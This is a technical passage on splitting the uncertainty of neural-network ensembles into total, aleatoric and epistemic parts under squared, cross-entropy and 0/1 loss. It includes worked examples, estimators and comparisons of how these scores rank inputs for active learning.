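For a numerical outcome, the variance of the means can be zero even when the networks disagree completely. Suppose network 1 always predicts y = 0, network 2 predicts −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the posterior gives each network probability one half. Both means are 0, so E is zero under squared loss. The noise variances are 0 and 1, so A and T are both 0.5. But a single outcome would reveal which network is right, since network 1 rules out ±1 and network 2 rules out 0.

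Someone who must report one number should report 0 whichever network is right. Learning which one is right would tell them how large their error will be but would not help them reduce it, so E = 0 is correct for this task.

Someone who must instead report a distribution can average the networks, which gives probability ½ to 0 and ¼ each to −1 and +1. The report should have given 0 a probability of 1 if network 1 is right, or −1 and +1 a probability of ½ each if network 2 is right. Either way, it gives the actual outcome half the probability it should have, so the regret under cross-entropy loss is exactly 1 bit.

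| Loss | What one reports | T | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | a number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | a distribution over numbers | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Brier | probabilities of −1, 0 and +1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Cross-entropy | probabilities of −1, 0 and +1 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |

Squaring itself is therefore not the problem. The Brier score also squares errors, but it squares errors in the class probabilities, which together specify the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score does the same for real-valued outcomes. For every threshold t, it takes the squared error of the predicted probability that y is at most t, then integrates over t. Its epistemic part is the variance of this probability across networks, also integrated over t.

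Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, derive uncertainty measures from this score and several others. They point out that squared error, treated as a score for a whole predicted distribution, is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean does equally well. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, offer a wider family of strictly proper scores for regression. The choice of kernel function controls, among other things, how sensitive the resulting measures are to the tails.

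Adding an action to the task can make the disagreement matter, even if the networks' predictions stay the same and the system doesn't report a distribution. Suppose the system can either predict a number under squared loss or abstain for a fixed loss of 0.25. Acting on the average, it should abstain, because predicting 0 has an expected loss of 0.5. If it were told the right network, it would predict 0 under network 1, with no loss, and abstain under network 2. The average expected loss would then be 0.125, so E is 0.125 instead of zero.

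Real ensembles can have a milder form of the same problem. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale et al., 2025) observes that when each network outputs a Gaussian, the variance-based epistemic score depends only on the predicted means. Five networks could agree on the mean but give noise variances anywhere from 0.01 to 10, and E would still be zero. If all the networks have the same noise variance, E is zero only when they predict the same distribution, because a Gaussian is determined by its mean and variance.

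Fishkov and colleagues examine how the scores change when the networks' noise estimates vary more. Their starting posterior has means spread uniformly between −1 and 1 and noise variances spread uniformly between 1 and 2. They then widen the range of noise variances to 0.5–2.5 and say that epistemic uncertainty should increase. Under squared loss it stays at 0.33, and A stays at 1.5. Their expectation is reasonable for a forecaster who reports a distribution, but the wider range doesn't increase the expected loss of one who reports a mean.

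How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Fishkov and colleagues also trained ensembles to read the number formed by four handwritten digits, and measured the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher epistemic score than a random familiar one. Averaged over data sets, this probability was 0.820 for a squared-error score proportional to the variance of the means, and 0.827 for a logarithmic score that also uses the noise variances. The difference is smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 0.01, so disagreement about the noise seems to have added little in this test.

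### Mistaking total variance for epistemic uncertainty

People often mistakenly report T, the full predictive variance, as epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal's loose use of the terms encourages this mistake, which is also easy to make in code. If a program repeatedly samples a network and then one outcome from that network's Gaussian, the variance of the outcomes estimates T. To estimate E, the program must take the variance of the networks' means instead. The opposite mistake is to call the variance of the outputs "total" or "predictive" when the networks output only a mean. That variance is E, which omits the noise.

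In the linear regression, T and E rank some inputs in opposite orders. T is higher at x = 0 than at x = −2 (2.87 against 2.43), although E is only about a quarter as large there. Someone using T to decide where to collect more data would choose the input where the model's uncertainty about the line is already lowest. T would also never fall below the noise variance, however much data they collected.

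Depeweg and colleagues showed the effect of this confusion in experiments that used entropy instead of variance. In one, they drew 750 inputs from three clusters centred on −4, 0 and 4, and added noise with a standard deviation of 3|cos(x/2)| to a sine curve. The noise is greatest at x = 0, in the middle of a cluster. The epistemic score was high in the gaps between clusters, where a new label would be most useful, but the total score did not distinguish those gaps.

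They then used each score to choose new training data for 150 rounds and measured the log-likelihood of held-out outcomes, where higher is better. Choosing by the epistemic score gave −1.79 and choosing by the total gave −1.92. On a simulated control problem with more complicated noise, the figures were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third problem, where each input had two likely outcomes, they were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because both scores rose towards the region with little data.

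## Cross-entropy loss: entropy and mutual information

Under cross-entropy loss, the system reports a probability for every class, and its loss is −log₂ q_y, where q_y is the probability it gave to the class that occurred. The loss is 1 bit if q_y is ½, 2 bits if it is ¼, and infinite if it is zero. Most classifiers train on this loss, so scores derived from it have the same scale as the training loss, apart from the base of the logarithm.

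If outcomes follow p, the expected loss of reporting q is

L(p, q) = −Σ p_k log₂ q_k = H(p) + D(p ‖ q).

The second form comes from adding and subtracting Σ p_k log₂ p_k. Only the divergence depends on q, and it is never negative. Since ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k) is at most Σ (q_k − p_k), which cannot exceed zero because p and q both sum to one. The divergence is zero only when q = p, so the best report is p itself, and the smallest expected loss is the Shannon entropy H(p).

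For a Bayesian neural network, the best report is therefore the predictive distribution p̄, and

T = H(p̄),

A = 𝔼_θ[H(p_θ)],

E = H(p̄) − 𝔼_θ[H(p_θ)] = 𝔼_θ[D(p_θ ‖ p̄)].

The regret at θ is D(p_θ ‖ p̄), the extra loss from reporting the average when the network with weights θ is right. E is also the mutual information between the label and the weights, because T is the entropy of the label when the weights are unknown and A is its average entropy once they are known. Franc and Paplham derive the same expressions, and under this loss their rule for abstaining lets the system answer when the mutual information E is at most δ bits.

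### Two networks, worked by hand

Suppose two equally likely networks give class 1 the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, with class 2 as the only alternative. Their average is 0.7.

| | Probability of class 1 | Entropy (bits) | Divergence to p̄ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.168 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.126 |
| Mean of the two rows | 0.7 | A = 0.734 | E = 0.147 |

The entropy of the average prediction is T = 0.881 bits, and 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147 bits, which equals the mean of the divergences.

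Mutual information also measures how much a label would reveal, on average, about which network is right. Before the label, each network has probability ½, so the uncertainty about the network is 1 bit. Class 1 occurs with probability 0.7 and raises the probability of network 1 to 0.64, which leaves 0.940 bits. Class 2 occurs with probability 0.3 and lowers the probability of network 1 to 0.17, which leaves 0.650 bits. On average 0.853 bits remain, so the label provides 0.147 bits of information about the network.

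### Why the divergence runs from each network to the average

The order of the arguments in the Kullback–Leibler divergence matters, and it follows from the definition of regret. Outcomes follow p_θ and the system reports p̄, so the regret is D(p_θ ‖ p̄). The reversed divergence, D(p̄ ‖ p_θ), is the penalty for reporting one network's prediction when outcomes follow the average. For the two networks above, its mean is 0.170 bits instead of 0.147. Some scores use the reversed divergence or compare networks in pairs, but they do not measure the regret of reporting p̄.

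The order matters most when a network gives some class a probability of zero. The reversed divergence is then infinite if any other plausible network gives that class a positive probability. D(p_θ ‖ p̄) stays finite for a finite set of networks, because p̄ gives a positive probability to every class that any of them does. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compare several stand-ins for the unknown true distribution in the second argument and find that only p̄ guarantees a finite result.

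Reporting p̄ is also what keeps the expected regret as low as possible. For any report q,

𝔼_θ[D(p_θ ‖ q)] = E + D(p̄ ‖ q).

If the system reported network 1's prediction instead of the average, its expected regret would be 0.147 + 0.222 = 0.368 bits (the terms are rounded). The 0.222 bits are the penalty for ignoring network 2.

Alamri and colleagues use the same identity with the true distribution p* in place of q. Adding A to both sides gives the sum A + E + D(p̄ ‖ p*). The third term is large when the average prediction gives a high probability to outcomes that rarely happen. Computing it requires knowing p*, and it can be large even when A and E are small, for instance when every network is confident and wrong in the same way.

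### How large mutual information can be

With K classes, E is at most log₂ K, because T cannot exceed log₂ K and A cannot be negative. E reaches this limit only if every network assigns probability 1 to a single class and the average of their predictions is uniform over the classes.

With M equally weighted networks, E is also at most log₂ M. The average gives each class at least 1/M of the probability any one network gives it, so the ratio p_m / p̄ inside the divergence never exceeds M. E reaches log₂ M when no two networks give positive probability to the same class, so a single label would identify the right network.

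The second limit is often the lower one in practice. An image classifier with 1,000 classes could have an epistemic uncertainty of up to 9.97 bits, but an ensemble of five networks can never give more than 2.32 bits. A threshold chosen for an ensemble of 20 may therefore be higher than any score an ensemble of five can give. Dividing the score by log₂ K to get a number between 0 and 1 doesn't fix this.

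Small samples also make E too low on average, even when it is far below the limit. Suppose the posterior contains only the two networks from the example, and a program draws two samples from it. Half the time it draws the same network twice and computes E = 0, and otherwise it computes 0.147. The average is 0.073, half the correct value. The estimate of the average entropy A is unbiased, so the whole shortfall comes from T. Because entropy is concave, a noisy estimate of p̄ has lower entropy, on average, than p̄ itself.

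As training data accumulate, E shrinks towards zero if the model is well behaved. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, with n training examples and under standard regularity conditions, E is approximately

(1 / 2n) Σ σ_k² / p_k

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Here σ_k²/n is roughly the posterior variance of the probability of class k, so doubling the data roughly halves E. The formula resembles the epistemic part of the Brier score, which also adds up these variances, but it divides each one by the probability of its class. Disagreement about a rare class therefore counts for more. The approximation is decent even for two networks as far apart as 0.9 and 0.5. The variance of each class's probability is 0.04, and ½(0.04/0.7 + 0.04/0.3) is 0.095 nats, or 0.137 bits.

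### Predictive entropy is a total score

According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the entropy of p̄, or predictive entropy, is the most widely accepted measure of predictive uncertainty. It is a sound measure of total uncertainty, but calling it a measure of epistemic uncertainty is a mistake, as it is for total variance.

If every network gives an ambiguous handwritten digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 4 and 0.5 of being a 9, T is 1 bit and E is zero. Predictive entropy therefore ranks this digit above the input with predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, where T is 0.881 bits and E is 0.147 bits. Labeling more such digits would leave the entropy at 1 bit, and BALD would give them the lowest possible priority.

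Since A is never negative, E cannot exceed the predictive entropy T, so an input with a predictive entropy of 0.05 bits has at most 0.05 bits of epistemic uncertainty. One can therefore use low entropy to rule out disagreement between the networks, but high entropy is not evidence that they disagree.

E = 0 for the ambiguous digit means only that the networks agree. Perhaps a small detail of the pen stroke identifies the digit, but none of the networks can represent that detail. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states more generally that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

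### A formula under a Dirichlet assumption

So far, E has come from averaging over a finite set of networks, but it also has an exact formula for some second-order distributions. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over probability vectors and has one positive parameter α_k per class. If S is the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class k is α_k / S, and a larger S means less spread around that average.

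Woo (2022), in *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks*, derives the mutual information under this assumption. The published expression is long, but one of the lemmas in the proof gives a shorter form for the average entropy, in nats:

A = ψ(S + 1) − Σ (α_k / S) ψ(α_k + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. T is the entropy of the averages α_k / S, and E is the difference.

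With two classes and both parameters equal to 1, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then T is 1 bit, A is 0.721 and E is 0.279. With both parameters equal to 10, the average is still 0.5, but the probabilities cluster around it and E falls to 0.035 bits. As both parameters approach zero, nearly all the plausible networks become certain of one class or the other, and E approaches 1 bit. (The value of 0.279 for a uniform distribution, which many people would call complete ignorance, is one reason why Wimmer and colleagues think mutual information measures conflict instead.)

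Woo applies the formula to a network with Monte Carlo dropout by fitting a Dirichlet distribution to the sampled predictions and plugging in the fitted parameters. In tests on images of handwritten digits and letters, training data chosen with the analytic score gave better accuracy than data chosen with the usual sample estimate, though each learning curve averages only three runs.

The fit can be very close with two classes. A Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance as the predictions 0.9 and 0.5 gives E = 0.146 bits, compared with 0.147 from the direct calculation. With three or more classes, the assumption is more restrictive, because S alone sets the spread for every class. A Dirichlet distribution cannot represent networks that agree on the probability of melanoma but disagree about lung cancer and lymphoma. For a given set of M networks, the direct calculation is exact,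 so the formula helps only if the fitted distribution approximates the full posterior better than the samples do.

### Regression: densities and units

When the outcome is a real number, the system reports a probability density, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the density at the observed value. The derivation is the same with integrals in place of sums. The best report is p̄, and the smallest attainable expected loss is the differential entropy,

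h(p) = −∫ p(y) log₂ p(y) dy.

Differential entropy can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1 (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*). An outcome spread evenly over half a metre has a density of 2 per metre and a differential entropy of −1 bit. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the entropy is log₂ σ + 2.05 bits, which is negative whenever σ is below 0.24. The entropy of a uniform or exponential distribution is also log₂ σ plus a constant (*Information Theory and Statistics*, 2015).

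A negative T is still a valid expected loss, since the loss is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. But zero no longer means no uncertainty, because as a prediction becomes perfectly precise, its differential entropy goes to minus infinity.

Differential entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. If the noise in a distance estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, its entropy is 0.31 bits in metres, 6.95 bits in centimetres and −9.66 bits in kilometres. *Measurement uncertainty relations for position and momentum* (2017), a physics paper, notes that the definition strictly makes sense only for quantities without a unit, because the density appears inside a logarithm.

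If we round the outcome to small steps of size Δ, it becomes a discrete variable whose ordinary entropy is close to h(p) − log₂ Δ. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) uses this relation to explain the negative values. The 6.95 bits are therefore roughly the ordinary entropy of the distance rounded to whole centimetres. Differential entropy leaves out the step size, which is the same for every distribution we might compare.

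Mutual information does not depend on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres adds 6.64 bits to both T and A, so their difference, E, stays the same. The divergence form also shows this, because it contains only a ratio of two densities. For the five networks that estimate the distance to a wall, each with a noise variance of 0.09, measuring in metres gives a T of 0.455 bits, an A of 0.310 and an E of 0.145. Measuring in centimetres gives a T of 7.099, an A of 6.954 and the same E. A threshold on T must therefore be adjusted when the units change, while a threshold on E can be kept. E is 32% of T in metres but 2% in centimetres, so the epistemic percentage of the total is not meaningful under this loss.

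Raising 2 to the power of a differential entropy gives the width of a uniform distribution with the same entropy. For the wall, the widths are 1.37 metres for the average prediction and 1.24 metres for a single network. Their ratio is 1.11, and its base-2 logarithm is E. Not knowing which network is right makes the prediction about 11% wider, whatever the unit of length.

E also stays the same under any smooth one-to-one transformation of the outcome, such as taking the logarithm of a price. The transformation changes T and A by amounts that can vary between inputs, so predictive entropy may rank inputs differently when the networks' predictions are expressed as log-prices instead of prices.

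### Estimating the entropy of a mixture

If each network predicts a Gaussian, A is the average of log₂ σ_m + 2.05 over the networks. T is the entropy of the averaged density, a mixture of Gaussians that may have several peaks, and it has no closed formula. With a single outcome variable, one can compute T by numerical integration on a grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of outcome variables.

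The standard alternative is Monte Carlo estimation. A program repeatedly picks a network at random and draws an outcome y from it, then averages −log₂ p̄(y) over the draws. For the wall, 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.03 bits, roughly a fifth of E. An input with a tenth of the wall's epistemic uncertainty would need about a hundred times as many draws for the same relative precision.

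Depeweg and colleagues used networks that take a random number as an extra input, which lets one network produce noise with two peaks but leaves no formula for its predictive density. So they drew outcomes from all the networks together and from each one separately, and estimated each entropy from the distances between neighbouring outcomes. Closely packed outcomes indicate low entropy. They warn that entropy is hard to estimate this way when the outcome has many dimensions.

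A quicker method replaces the mixture with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Fishkov and colleagues list the resulting estimate of E. In bits, it is half the base-2 logarithm of the total variance minus half the average base-2 logarithm of the networks' noise variances. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so this estimate is never too low. For the wall it is ½ log₂(0.11/0.09) = 0.145 bits, which agrees with the exact answer to three decimals. The estimate becomes much too high when the networks' predictions are far apart.

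Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, avoid sampling by using a distance d between each pair of networks' predictions, which does have a formula for Gaussians:

Ê = −(1/M) Σ_i log₂[ (1/M) Σ_j exp(−d(p_i, p_j)) ].

If all the networks agree, every distance is zero and so is Ê. If they are all very far apart, only the terms with i = j matter, and Ê is log₂ M, the highest value E can take. Ê is an upper bound on E when d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a lower bound when d is the Bhattacharyya distance, −log ∫ √(p_i p_j) dy.

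For two equally likely Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the estimates in bits are:

| Distance between the means | Exact E | Single Gaussian | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 2σ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 20σ | 1.00 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the two networks' predicted means are 20σ apart, the single-Gaussian approximation gives a mutual information of more than 3 bits, although the maximum for two networks is 1 bit. The pairwise bounds are exact at this separation but loose when the predictions overlap.

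Berry and Meger tested the estimators by using them to choose training data for models of six systems. On the five with at most 32 outcome variables, the Monte Carlo estimate and the Kullback–Leibler version led to similar errors after 100 rounds. On the sixth, a simulated humanoid robot with 257 outcome variables, the error was 3.40 with the Kullback–Leibler version, 6.59 with data chosen at random, and 10.71 with Monte Carlo. The Monte Carlo method was still estimating mutual information, but with that many outcome variables its estimates were a worse guide to choosing data than random selection.

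## 0/1 loss: confidence and the expected gain in accuracy

Many classifiers report no probabilities to their users. An image sorter, for example, names one class per photo, and people judge it by how often it is wrong. The corresponding loss is 0/1 loss, which is 1 if the named class is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average over a test set is the error rate.

If outcomes follow p, naming class a has an expected loss of 1 − p_a. The best choice is therefore the most probable class, and the smallest attainable expected loss is 1 − max p, where max p is the largest class probability in p. A Bayesian neural network should name the most probable class under p̄, and

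T = 1 − max p̄,

A = 𝔼_θ[1 − max p_θ],

E = 𝔼_θ[max p_θ] − max p̄.

Franc and Paplham derive the same expressions. The largest probability in a prediction is usually called its confidence, so E is the average confidence of the individual networks minus the confidence of their average prediction.

E is also the expected gain in accuracy from learning the true weights. Under the model's posterior, the predicted class is correct with probability max p̄. If the true weights were known, the prediction would be that network's top class, which is correct with probability max p_θ. This probability averages 1 − A over the posterior. If E averages 0.02 over 10,000 photos, the expected gain is about 200 more correct answers. The actual gain may be larger or smaller, depending on how good the posterior is.

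With K classes, E is at most 1 − 1/K (0.5 for two classes), and with M equally weighted networks it is also at most 1 − 1/M. Small ensembles again give values that are too low on average. For example, if there are two classes and half the posterior gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 while the other half gives it 0.4, E is 0.1. An ensemble of five networks drawn from this posterior gives 0.0625 on average, because most of the five always give the same class 0.6, which raises that class's average probability above the correct 0.5.

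### A class that no network ranks first

Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Active Learning by Soft Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty*, use an example with three classes and two networks. With equal weights on the networks, the numbers are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Confidence | Regret of naming class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
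| Network 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mean of the two rows | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.475 | E = 0.075 |

The average prediction gives class 2 the highest probability, although neither network does. Class 2 is the right choice when we don't know which network to believe, because it is a close second for both, while classes 1 and 3 would each be a poor guess under one of them. The expected accuracy is 40%. Knowing the true weights would raise it to 47.5%, so E is 0.075, T is 0.6 and A is 0.525.

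### When the score is zero

Let c be the class the system predicts. The regret at θ is max p_θ − p_θ(c), the difference between that network's highest class probability and the probability it gives c. Regret is never negative, so the average regret E is zero if and only if every network with posterior weight has zero regret, which means that c is a top class for all of them.

The argument also holds when classes tie. If two classes tie for the highest probability under p̄, E is the same whichever one the system predicts, so when E is zero both must be top classes for every network. In the earlier photo example, one network gave "dog" a probability of exactly 0.5. "Dog" is still a top class for that network, as it is for the other four, which is why T and A were both 0.3 and E was zero.

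The condition doesn't limit how far the probabilities can differ. Suppose one network gives three classes the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The first is almost certain and the second gives nearly uniform probabilities, but both rank class 1 highest. The average confidence and the confidence of the average are both 0.66, so E is zero.

### Proper but not strictly proper

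Like the clinic's loss in the treatment example, 0/1 loss becomes a proper scoring rule when a forecaster reports a whole distribution q and incurs a loss of 1 whenever the outcome is not the most probable class under q. It is not strictly proper, because every report with the same top class as the forecaster's belief has the same expected loss. For example, a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an expected loss of 0.5 whether they report that belief or (1, 0, 0). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe proper scoring rules as encouraging forecasters to be careful and honest, but 0/1 loss encourages honesty only about which class is most probable.

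A loss that looks smoother doesn't necessarily help. With two classes, suppose we score the reported probability q of class 1 by its absolute error, |q − y|, where y is 1 or 0. The expected loss is linear in q, so the best report is always 0 or 1, and the smallest expected loss is again 1 − max p. T, A and E are therefore the same as under 0/1 loss.

Hofman and colleagues describe the epistemic score as insensitive to differences in the probabilities that leave the top class unchanged. This is appropriate for a system that only names classes. Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier*, call such differences "objective-irrelevant". They plot a two-class model with one input feature. The plausible probabilities of class 1 vary most at the two ends of the input range, but at each end they all lie on the same side of 0.5. In the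 middle they vary less but fall on both sides of 0.5, so learning the true weights could change the predicted class only there.

0/1 loss depends only on the predicted class, which is a problem when someone also uses the probabilities. Tan, Du and Buntine (2021), in *Diversity Enhanced Active Learning with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give medicine as an example of a field where good probabilities may matter more than raw classification errors.

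Even for a plain decision, the 0/1 score is right only if all mistakes are equally bad. The clinic from earlier loses four times as much by missing a sick patient as by treating a healthy one, so it should treat at any probability of disease above 0.2. With two classes, 0/1 loss puts the boundary at 0.5. The clinic's five networks gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.26. The 0/1 score is 0.04, and all of it comes from the network at 0.6, the only one on the other side of 0.5 from the average. Under the clinic's own loss the score is 0.30, and it comes entirely from the three networks at 0.1, which are below the 0.2 boundary while the average is above it.

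The score can also produce many ties. If all five members of an ensemble agree on the top class for nine images in ten, those images all score exactly zero. Someone who wants the 20% of images with the highest epistemic uncertainty would have to pick half of them by some other rule.

### An older use of the same score

Both of the 2021 papers by Zhao and colleagues contain the formula for this epistemic term, so Hofman and colleagues were not quite right when they wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, machine learning had not used it before. In the 2021 papers, the formula gives one input's contribution to the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU), a measure from 2013 that averages the expected regret over all inputs. Tan and colleagues restate the formula. Both groups judge whether to label an input by how much the label would lower E on average across all inputs, rather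 than by E at that input.

A new label can raise or lower A, but averaged over the model's predicted label probabilities, A stays the same. Any expected fall in E is therefore matched by an equal expected fall in T, the expected error rate. This means that choosing the input whose label is expected to lower MOCU most is the same as choosing the one whose label is expected to lower the error rate most, which Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001.

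Looking one label ahead in this way shows another drawback of a rule that is not strictly proper. If network 1 in the three-class example instead has a weight of 0.95, the system predicts class 1, and E is 0.015 because network 2 may still be right. One more label at this input would favor network 2 most strongly if it were class 3, but even that would only lower the weight of network 1 to 0.81, and the system would still predict class 1. No single label can change the prediction, so the calculation gives the label a value of zero. Two labels of class 3 in a row would lower the weight to 0.48 and change the prediction to class 2, but a calculation that looks only one label ahead can't account for this.

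If the same happens at every available input, all candidates have a value of zero and the method chooses among them at random, even though E is still positive. This happens because E is piecewise linear in the networks' weights, with one piece for each class the system might name, and Jensen's inequality gives no gain unless the possible updates reach more than one piece.

The proposed remedies all add some curvature:

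- *Uncertainty-Aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier* multiplies the E of each input by 1 − cE, with c between 0 and 1. Inputs where E is zero still contribute nothing, so the method continues to ignore disagreement that cannot affect a prediction.
- *Bayesian Active Learning by Soft Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty* replaces max p̄ with a smooth approximation, (1/k) ln Σ exp(k p̄_y), which approaches the true maximum as k grows.
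- Tan and colleagues drop 0/1 loss and use the logarithmic or Brier score instead.

Zhao and colleagues prove that their weighted version converges to the classifier that is optimal under the true weights. Tan and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that the posterior itself converges to the true weights, assuming that the prior allows for them and that different weights make distinguishable predictions. Predicting the right class does not require the posterior to converge in this way. These guarantees do not establish how well such methods choose data in experiments.

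### Maximum softmax confidence

A single trained network also has a confidence, the largest probability in its softmax output, and many systems abstain when it is low. Franc and Paplham describe this as the standard baseline for abstaining under 0/1 loss. The rule assumes the network is correct, so the only uncertainty it can express is noise in the labels. With an ensemble, people use the confidence of the average prediction. One minus this confidence, which *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020) lists among the popular measures of uncertainty, is a good measure, but only of T.

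Like predictive entropy, confidence can't separate T into its parts. Confidence is 0.5 when every network gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, and also when half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. E is zero in the first case and 0.5 in the second. High confidence does limit E. When confidence is 0.95, the expected gain in accuracy is at most five percentage points.

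### The variation ratio

The variation ratio is harder to classify because two calculations share the name. Gal's version samples one label from the softmax output of each pass through the network, then takes the share of these labels that differ from the most common one. As the number of passes grows, this share approaches 1 − max p̄, the formula from the start of this report, so it estimates total uncertainty.

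The other version has no random draw, and each network votes for its top class. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) turns each dropout pass into a label this way and calls the share of minority votes epistemic uncertainty. This share is closer to E. Both scores are zero when all the networks vote for the same class and, apart from ties, only then.

Away from zero they can differ greatly, because a vote does not record how narrowly a network preferred its top class. In each row below, five networks predict one of two classes:

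| Probabilities of class 1 | T | A | E | Minority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 from all five | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 from three, 0.49 from two | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 from three, 0.01 from two | 0.402 | 0.010 | 0.392 | 0.4 |

The variation ratio by votes is 0.4 in both the middle and bottom rows, but E is 49 times as large in the bottom row. In the middle row, the networks nearly agree that the outcome is a coin toss, so knowing which of them is right would raise the expected accuracy by less than one percentage point.

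When the class with the most votes also has the highest average probability, E equals the share of minority votes times an average margin. For each network in the minority, the margin is the probability it gives its own top class minus the probability it gives the winning class. The average margin is 0.02 in the middle row and 0.98 in the bottom row. The formula fails when the class with the most votes doesn't have the highest average probability. If four networks give class 1 a probability of 0.6 and a fifth gives it 0, class 1 gets four of the five votes, but its average probability is only 0.48. The system should therefore name class 2, and E is 0.16.

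Wojcik (2023) uses a dropout network in *BFBrain* to check whether candidate theories in particle physics allow a stable vacuum. He notes that the variation ratio is not clearly a measure of either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. It tends to be high when the networks' outputs are all near ½, because small differences between them can then change which class each network votes for. Choosing new training data by variation ratio could therefore favour inputs like the one in the middle row, where there is almost nothing to learn about which class to name.

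## When the three losses order inputs differently

Mutual information, variance and the 0/1 score are each the right epistemic score for their own loss, but they can differ in which input they rank as most uncertain. Three inputs are enough to show this, with two classes and two equally likely networks for each.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 probabilities | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.01 and 0.21 |
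| Average prediction for class 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| **Epistemic:** mutual information (bits) | 0.147 | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| Variance of the class 1 probability | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0/1 regret | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total:** entropy (bits) | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Variance of the outcome | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| 0/1 loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

Mutual information ranks input 1 first and input 2 last. Variance also ranks input 1 first but gives the other two the same score. The 0/1 score ranks input 2 first and gives the others zero. All three totals rank input 2 first and input 3 last.

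### Which side of the boundary

Suppose we could find out which network is right at only one of these inputs. At input 1 the networks are furthest apart, but no class is more probable than class 1 under either, so the system would predict class 1 whichever network is right. At input 2 the gap is half as wide, but the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 fall on either side of 0.5, so knowing the right network would raise the expected accuracy from 50% to 60%. At input 3 both networks favour class 2, so knowing the right one would not change the prediction.

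The reversal doesn't require the probability at input 1 to be exactly 0.5. If that probability were 0.49, the 0/1 score at input 1 would be 0.01, still only a tenth of the score at input 2.

The ordering changes again with a different decision boundary. If class 1 is the disease from the clinic example, treatment is the better choice at any probability above 0.2. The clinic's epistemic scores are then 0, 0 and 0.025 for inputs 1, 2 and 3, because the networks' predictions lead to different actions only at input 3. Resolving the epistemic uncertainty is therefore most useful at input 1 for a forecaster with log loss, at input 2 for a system that names the more likely class, and at input 3 for the clinic.

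### Equal variances, unequal mutual information

At both input 2 and input 3, the two networks' probabilities for class 1 differ by 0.2, so the variances are equal. The mutual information is three times as high at input 3 because log loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities. One network's probability for class 1 is 1.5 times the other's at input 2 and 21 times the other's at input 3. Class 1 is rare at input 3, but if it occurs, the probability that the network that gave it 0.21 is right rises from 0.5 to 0.95. At input 2, the same outcome raises the probability that the network that gave it 0.6 is right only from 0.5 to 0.6.

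Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive a formula that makes the effect explicit. They expand the entropy of each network's prediction around the average prediction p̄. The first-order terms average to zero, because the networks' deviations from p̄ do. The second derivative of the entropy with respect to p_k, in nats, is −1/p_k, and there are no cross terms between classes. The average entropy is therefore lower than the entropy of p̄ by about half the sum of Var(p_k)/p̄_k, and this difference is the mutual information:

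mutual information in nats ≈ ½ Σ_k Var(p_k) / p̄_k.

The same expression appeared earlier as a large-sample limit, but here it holds for any amount of data as long as the networks are close together. Alamri and colleagues attribute the difference from the Brier score to curvature, which grows as 1/p for log loss and is constant for squared loss.

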